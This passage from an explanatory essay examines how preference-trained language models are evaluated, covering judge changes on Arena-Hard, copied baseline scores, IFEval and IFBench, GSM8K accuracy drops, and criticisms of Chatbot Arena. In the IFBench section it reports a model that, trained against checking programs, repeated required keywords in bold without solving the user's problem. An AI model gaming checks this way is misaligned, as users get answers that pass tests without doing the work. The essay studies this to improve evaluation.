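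Most of the disagreement comes from the SFT checkpoint, which gained 23.1 points, and the CPO checkpoint, which gained at least 10.8. The other scores changed by less than 5 points. Among the other seven methods, SimPO still ranks first. DPO, R-DPO and IPO again take the next three places, but in reverse order, and ORPO, KTO and SLiC-HF again come last.

### Possible causes

The most obvious possible explanation is the change of judge. GPT-4.1 may score weak models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, as Claude 3 Opus did in LMSYS's tests, and that alone would raise nearly all the scores. But DPO's score hardly changed, so GPT-4.1 would also have to mark down something that preference training adds, by almost exactly enough to cancel the increase. CPO's supervised term may keep it closer to the SFT model, which could explain its high score, but ORPO and SLiC-HF also have a supervised term and gained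 little or nothing.

Another possible explanation is the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A model may ramble or fail to stop if the template differs from the one used in its training. Meng and colleagues suggest a template mismatch as one reason for weak results on other tests. All these checkpoints were trained from the same SFT model, so a wrong template should have affected all of them to some extent. It could have hurt some more than others, but then DPO's unchanged score would again be a coincidence.

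Different decoding settings, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length, could also change the scores. A limit that cut off long answers would favour the SFT model, which wrote the shortest answers, and hurt CPO, which wrote the longest and came second.

The remaining explanation is that the SFT entry in the rerun is the wrong model. Its original score of 3.3% looks normal, since Gorbatovski and colleagues report 2.6% for a very similar model. The new score is much closer to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 22.3% in the original experiment. The 9.2% on v2.0 is also surprisingly high for a base model tuned only on UltraChat. It equals the leaderboard score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, although that score came from a different judge. A wrong file could produce this pattern, but the scores are the only evidence for it, and CPO would need a similar explanation. Qu and colleagues ran the released SimPO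 checkpoints on six tests with answer keys and got results very similar to the others they had, so at least some of the released weights seem to be correct.

The rerun changed several things at once, so its results don't identify the cause. To narrow it down, a researcher could generate one new set of answers from the SFT and DPO checkpoints and have both GPT-4.1 and a judge from another company compare them with the baseline's. If both judges prefer the SFT model, the old judge or the new answers are responsible. If only GPT-4.1 prefers it, GPT-4.1 is responsible. Reading twenty of the SFT model's answers would probably reveal a wrong template or model sooner.

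Until someone does this, the rerun is weak evidence that preference training harmed these models. Qu and colleagues' own AlpacaEval 2 results put DPO ahead of the SFT model, 19.2% to 6.8%, and the Arena-Hard results in the other two papers also favour preference training. But if several current judges confirmed the SFT model's lead, it would mean that much of the improvement reported since 2024 depended on using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

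The retirement also affects AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge and baseline model. The baseline's stored answers remain usable, but nobody can get new judgments from the original judge. Qu and colleagues still use AlpacaEval 2 for their main results and do not name the judge. If they used a replacement, their win rates are comparable with one another but not with those in older papers.

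### Copied baseline scores

Training and judging eight rival methods is expensive, so a researcher may copy their scores from an earlier paper and run only the new method. This was risky even when the original judge was available, because someone else had tuned the baselines. Now that the original judge is unavailable, a different one has to score the new method, so the new score and the copied ones come from different tests.

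Suppose a new method, also trained from the Llama-3-8B base model, gets 21.0% on Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It looks 2.4 points worse than SimPO's published 23.4%, but 0.9 points better than SimPO's 20.1% from the rerun. It also looks 17.7 points better than the SFT model's published score, but 5.4 points worse than the SFT model's score from the rerun.

Copying scores from earlier papers also spreads errors. For the Llama-3 base model, Meng and colleagues' main and detailed results contain the same three sets of AlpacaEval 2 scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but assign them to different methods. CPO's Arena-Hard score is 5.8% in one place and 11.6% in the other. For the Mistral base model, R-DPO scores 8.0% in the main results, but 9.9% with an interval from 8.4% to 11.1% in the detailed ones. *ConfPO* lists R-DPO at 8.0% with exactly that interval, an impossible entry that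 almost certainly combines the score from one table with the interval from the other.

Rescoring one released checkpoint with the new judge isn't enough to justify copying the other published scores, even if the new score matches the published one. In the rerun, DPO's new score was within half a point of the old one, so an author who tested only DPO would have concluded that the two judges were interchangeable. The check should cover several checkpoints, including the SFT model.

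Rescoring all of Meng and colleagues' checkpoints is safer and often affordable, because they are public and need no new training. At LMSYS's 2024 estimate of $25 per model, judging the SFT model and nine trained checkpoints would cost about $250, and using a good open-weight judge would now cost much less. Rescoring puts all the scores on the same scale, but it doesn't make the tuning fair. To claim that a new loss beats DPO, an author still has to retrain DPO with a search as wide as the one for the new method, including values of $\beta$ below 0.01.

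Authors who still want to include published scores for context can put them in a separate part of the table, with the judge's exact version, without calculating differences between those scores and their own. A new score on Arena-Hard v0.1 isn't comparable with earlier ones without the original judge, so authors can choose the prompts and baseline that best suit their models.

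## Checking a gain against other evidence

A win rate measures what a judge prefers. A new method could raise it by making answers more accurate or only by making them sound more confident, and more verdicts from the same judge would not show which. To find out, researchers can score some kinds of answers with a program, ask people to vote on answers, or alter answers to see what the judge reacts to.

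### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided judges by using instructions that a short program can check. Their benchmark, IFEval, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of instruction. One type requires the model to mention a keyword, such as "AI", at least three times. The program passes any answer with three or more mentions, so an excellent essay with only two fails. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the answer obeys every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions obeyed.

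By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and built IFBench from 58 new ones. They attached these to 300 unreleased prompts from WildChat users. One constraint requires two statements for every question, so an answer with eight statements must have exactly four questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

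Pyatkin and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The last two rows show models they trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the checking programs.

| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 76.2% |
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 84.3% |
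| DPO, then constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% | 83.2% |
| DPO, then constraint training with a reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% | – |

DPO improved all four scores, so its gain on AlpacaEval 2 is unlikely to be due only to style. The evidence from IFEval is fairly strong. If the scores are prompt-level, the 8.3-point gain is more than three standard errors even without pairing the prompts. The gain on IFBench is only 1.4 standard errors, because 300 prompts with low scores give a wide interval.

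However, reinforcement learning teaches such constraints better than DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues built preference pairs in which the preferred answer satisfied every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. DPO on these pairs raised the SFT model's IFEval score to 76.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised it to 85.8%. For the model already trained with DPO, a second round of DPO slightly lowered its IFEval score, to 79.7%, but raised its IFBench score to 29.3%.

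The third row of the table shows that a model can also pass a program's checks without answering well. Constraint training raised the IFEval score by 11 points and cut the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords in the answer. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Adding a reward model, which raised the reward for a good answer and lowered it for a poor one, restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but lost much of the gain on IFBench.

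Checkable constraints also cover only a small part of what users ask for. *LIFT* (2026) criticises existing tests for leaving out requirements about content and requirements that apply to only part of an answer. Testing such requirements often needs a judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on IFEval and IFBench, but adds FollowBench, judged by GPT-4o-mini, for instructions that code cannot verify.

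### Mathematics after preference training

Meng and colleagues tested their checkpoints on six benchmarks with answer keys and reported the results in an appendix. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both DPO and SimPO raised the win rates, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. The 18.9-point drop with DPO is about ten standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for several methods on all four starting models.

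| Method | Llama-3 Instruct | Llama-3 base | Mistral Instruct | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 68.7% | 46.3% | 40.5% | 28.1% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 38.7% | 40.3% | 21.8% |
| SimPO | 50.7% | 31.5% | 35.3% | 22.2% |
| R-DPO | 43.9% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 18.1% |
| KTO | 57.0% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| CPO | 67.4% | 46.9% | 38.7% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 64.6% | 50.0% | 36.9% | 42.2% |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the methods with the highest length-controlled win rates tended to reduce maths accuracy the most. The Spearman correlation between win rate and GSM8K accuracy across all nine methods is −0.85. The pattern is not universal, since DPO barely reduced Mistral Instruct's maths accuracy, and ORPO improved that of both base models.

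Scores on the other tests changed differently. With SimPO, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.4 points. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 51.7% to 60.7%. Averaging the six test scores would hide most of these differences.

Meng and colleagues suggest several causes for the drop in mathematics, including the training data, the settings and a mismatched chat template. They also point to the loss, which can widen the gap between two answers without making the preferred one more probable. This is a particular problem in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token, so lowering the probability of one can lower that of the other. A supervised term counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the preferred answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct,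 the four methods with such a term kept GSM8K accuracy between 64.6% and 67.4%, while the five without one fell to between 43.9% and 58.2%.

After users complained about the released Llama checkpoints, Meng and colleagues varied the learning rate. They also trained Gemma-2-9B-it. These GSM8K and MMLU scores differ from the earlier ones because the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
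|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemma with DPO | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemma with SimPO (released) | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the Llama model's win rate by 9.1 points but lowered its GSM8K score by 19.6 points. The lower rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical performance and still improved the win rate by 18.6 points. Much of the loss therefore came from the higher learning rate, and a search based only on AlpacaEval 2 would have picked the worst setting for mathematics. Neither method clearly harmed the Gemma model.

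### What human votes add

The released Gemma model scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, well above the 55.0% that GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version scored against the same baseline. Taken literally, these scores imply that the nine-billion-parameter model would beat GPT-4 Turbo in about 68% of direct comparisons at equal length. Scores on Arena-Hard v0.1 already contradicted this. Gemma scored 59.1% and GPT-4 Turbo 82.6%, which implies that Gemma would win only about 23% of comparisons. Tone and layout may decide more verdicts on AlpacaEval 2's everyday requests than on Arena-Hard's technical problems.

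Meng and colleagues then submitted the model to Chatbot Arena. By 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th, and it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than ten billion parameters. People who didn't know which model they were reading thus confirmed that training had improved its answers, at least in their eyes, but not that the model was better than the best commercial ones.

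The two results can both be right because they measure different things. The 72.4% estimates how often a judge would prefer the model's answers to one opponent's on 805 fixed prompts if the answers were equally long. The rank is based on votes comparing the model with many opponents, on prompts that visitors typed, with answers at their actual length.

Rank is also a poor measure of the size of an improvement, since eleven places can cover a large or small difference in score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes two model variants that were 38 Elo points apart and had nine other models between them. If the leaderboard was equally crowded in September 2024, eleven places corresponded to roughly 40 points, or a 56% chance of beating the original model. AlpacaEval 2 implies 72%, and Arena-Hard 68%. The 56% is a rough estimate, but the gap fits Kargi and Salinas's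 finding that judges tend to exaggerate the distances between models.

The votes are not evidence that SimPO is better than DPO, because the Gemma model trained with DPO was not included in the comparison. The two models scored only 0.2 points apart on Arena-Hard. Testing the training method, rather than one checkpoint, would have required submitting both models.

### How far to trust Chatbot Arena's ranking

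Researchers use Chatbot Arena to validate both models and benchmarks, so faults in its ranking also affect those validations. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, examined data on two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main complaint is that some companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that any developer may test several variants if capacity allows, and that this policy has been public since March 2024.

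Researchers and LMArena disagree widely about how much testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best inflates its score. Singh and colleagues report two different results from a simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and one of about 50 from twenty. Both depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. If the variants' ratings are normally distributed, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

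LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. If every vote were an even contest, a rating from 3,000 votes would have a standard error of about six points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would look about 14 points better than it was. Fresh votes after release would remove the excess. But real variants differ, and a company that tries many can find one that voters actually prefer. LMArena considers this a proper use of a benchmark. It still makes comparisons between companies unfair, just as tuning a new method more than DPO makes a comparison of the two methods unfair.

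Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that the intervals overlap, and the difference is indeed ordinary noise. This is a problem for anyone comparing two training methods, because a 17-point gap, which corresponds to a 52% chance of winning, can appear between identical models.

Rankings also become outdated. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The prompts changed over the same period, with the share in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's rating is therefore based on older prompts than the ratings of current models, and in a small simulation this difference alone changed the order of four models.

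These problems do little to weaken the Gemma result. The developers used only automatic scores while building the model, so they did not choose it for its votes, and the original Gemma was on the same leaderboard. Chatbot Arena remains a reasonable reference for models that are far apart in score and were voted on at about the same time, but it can't settle which of two models is better when they are only ten or twenty points apart.

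In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training data from Chatbot Arena. As that share increased, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the baseline, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its MMLU score stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%. LMArena replies, correctly, that Arena-Hard is not Chatbot Arena and involves no human votes. That answers the claim about the leaderboard, but the result still matters to anyone who uses Arena-Hard to compare methods, because training data from the same source as the test can more than double a win rate. MMLU is a poor check on whether the model overfitted, since a multiple-choice test would miss a general improvement in conversation. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check.

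### What the judge responds to

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what Arena-Hard's judge rewards by rewriting its instructions so that it rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, and averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

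These correlations don't prove that style decides the verdict, because a model that writes well may also be right more often. Feuer and colleagues therefore ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that would make several ratings rise and fall together. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, they found three factors that together explain 64% of the variance. The table gives the loadings, which are the correlations between each rating and each factor.

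| Rating | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| **Share of variance** | **41%** | **12%** | **11%** |

Correctness, completeness and style load almost equally on the largest factor, so all three ratings seem to reflect one general impression of an answer. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a lack of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure of one quality also picks up others. This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests, because the ratings overlap too much to show that style outweighs correctness. The instructions also defined style unusually, favouring varied vocabulary and a friendly tone and discouraging long lists, so the style rating does not measure markdown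 or length, the features that style control removes.

Altering the answers gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues changed their best model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, and making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes differ in size because a single false sentence leaves the rest of an answer intact, while sarcasm runs through all of it. The shortened answers also lost tips and code comments that a user might want. Even so, an important false statement should lower the score by more than 13%, and anyone testing a new judge could repeat this check for little money.

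### Knowledge, safety and instruction following

Feuer and colleagues also assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with answer keys. It has 152,380 items: about 129,000 on safety, 22,550 on knowledge and reasoning, and only 740 on instruction following. The table shows scores before and after DPO for three Llama-3-8B models that differ in their supervised training data.

| Supervised data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
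|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half or more in every case. Knowledge scores fell slightly each time, but by more than their margin of error of about 0.5 points. Safety scores rose, but the increase was clear only for Magpie. The instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, which is too wide to tell whether DPO helped or hurt instruction following.

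In a comparison of five methods on the UltraChat model, the ranking on Arena-Hard was nearly the reverse of the ranking on knowledge, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9. IPO came first on Arena-Hard and last on knowledge, while ORPO had the best knowledge score and the worst safety score. No method beat the SFT model on all three measures.

The data from Feuer and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that judge preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys. With so few models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. The small changes after DPO are also uncertain. The paper gives the UltraChat model with DPO a safety score of 48.5 in one place and 46.8 in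 another, a difference larger than most of the effects. Test settings can matter even more. One Mistral model's LiveBench average fell from 14.1 to 3.8 when the researchers used a different chat template. The safest reading is that a large gain on Arena-Hard is almost no evidence about whether a model knows more.

### The case for measuring preference

A defender of win rates could accept all these results. Preference optimisation trains a model to give answers that people or their stand-ins prefer, so a preference test measures what methods like DPO are designed to improve, which is not arithmetic. Tests with answer keys also miss much of what makes an assistant useful, such as explaining a point clearly or noticing what the user needs, which is why Zheng and colleagues turned to judges.

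Pyatkin and colleagues' results strengthen this case. The model that filled its answer with keywords had been trained to satisfy the checking programs, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell. A preference test can therefore reveal gaming of a program-scored test, just as GSM8K revealed a drawback that AlpacaEval 2 had not.

The argument's weakness is that people can only penalise faults they notice. A reader who asks a question because they don't know the answer may well prefer a confident mistake. Model judges miss the same faults, so their agreement with human votes cannot reveal them. In much of this research, other models also supplied the training preferences, so a high win rate may reflect only agreement between models.

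The tests a paper needs depend on what it claims. Feuer and colleagues found that papers relying mainly on judges often promise better reasoning or accuracy in their abstracts. By their count, 8 of 19 papers on post-training methods and data used only judges in the main text. Preferences, preferably including human ones, are enough to support a claim that people will like the answers more, but a claim of better reasoning needs a test of reasoning. The choice of checkpoint likewise depends on its intended use. For a mathematics tutor, the SimPO model with a 44.6% win rate and 77.0% on GSM8K is a better choice than the released one, with a 53.7% win rate and 57.4% on GSM8K. Someone who mostly wants help with emails might reasonably choose the released one.
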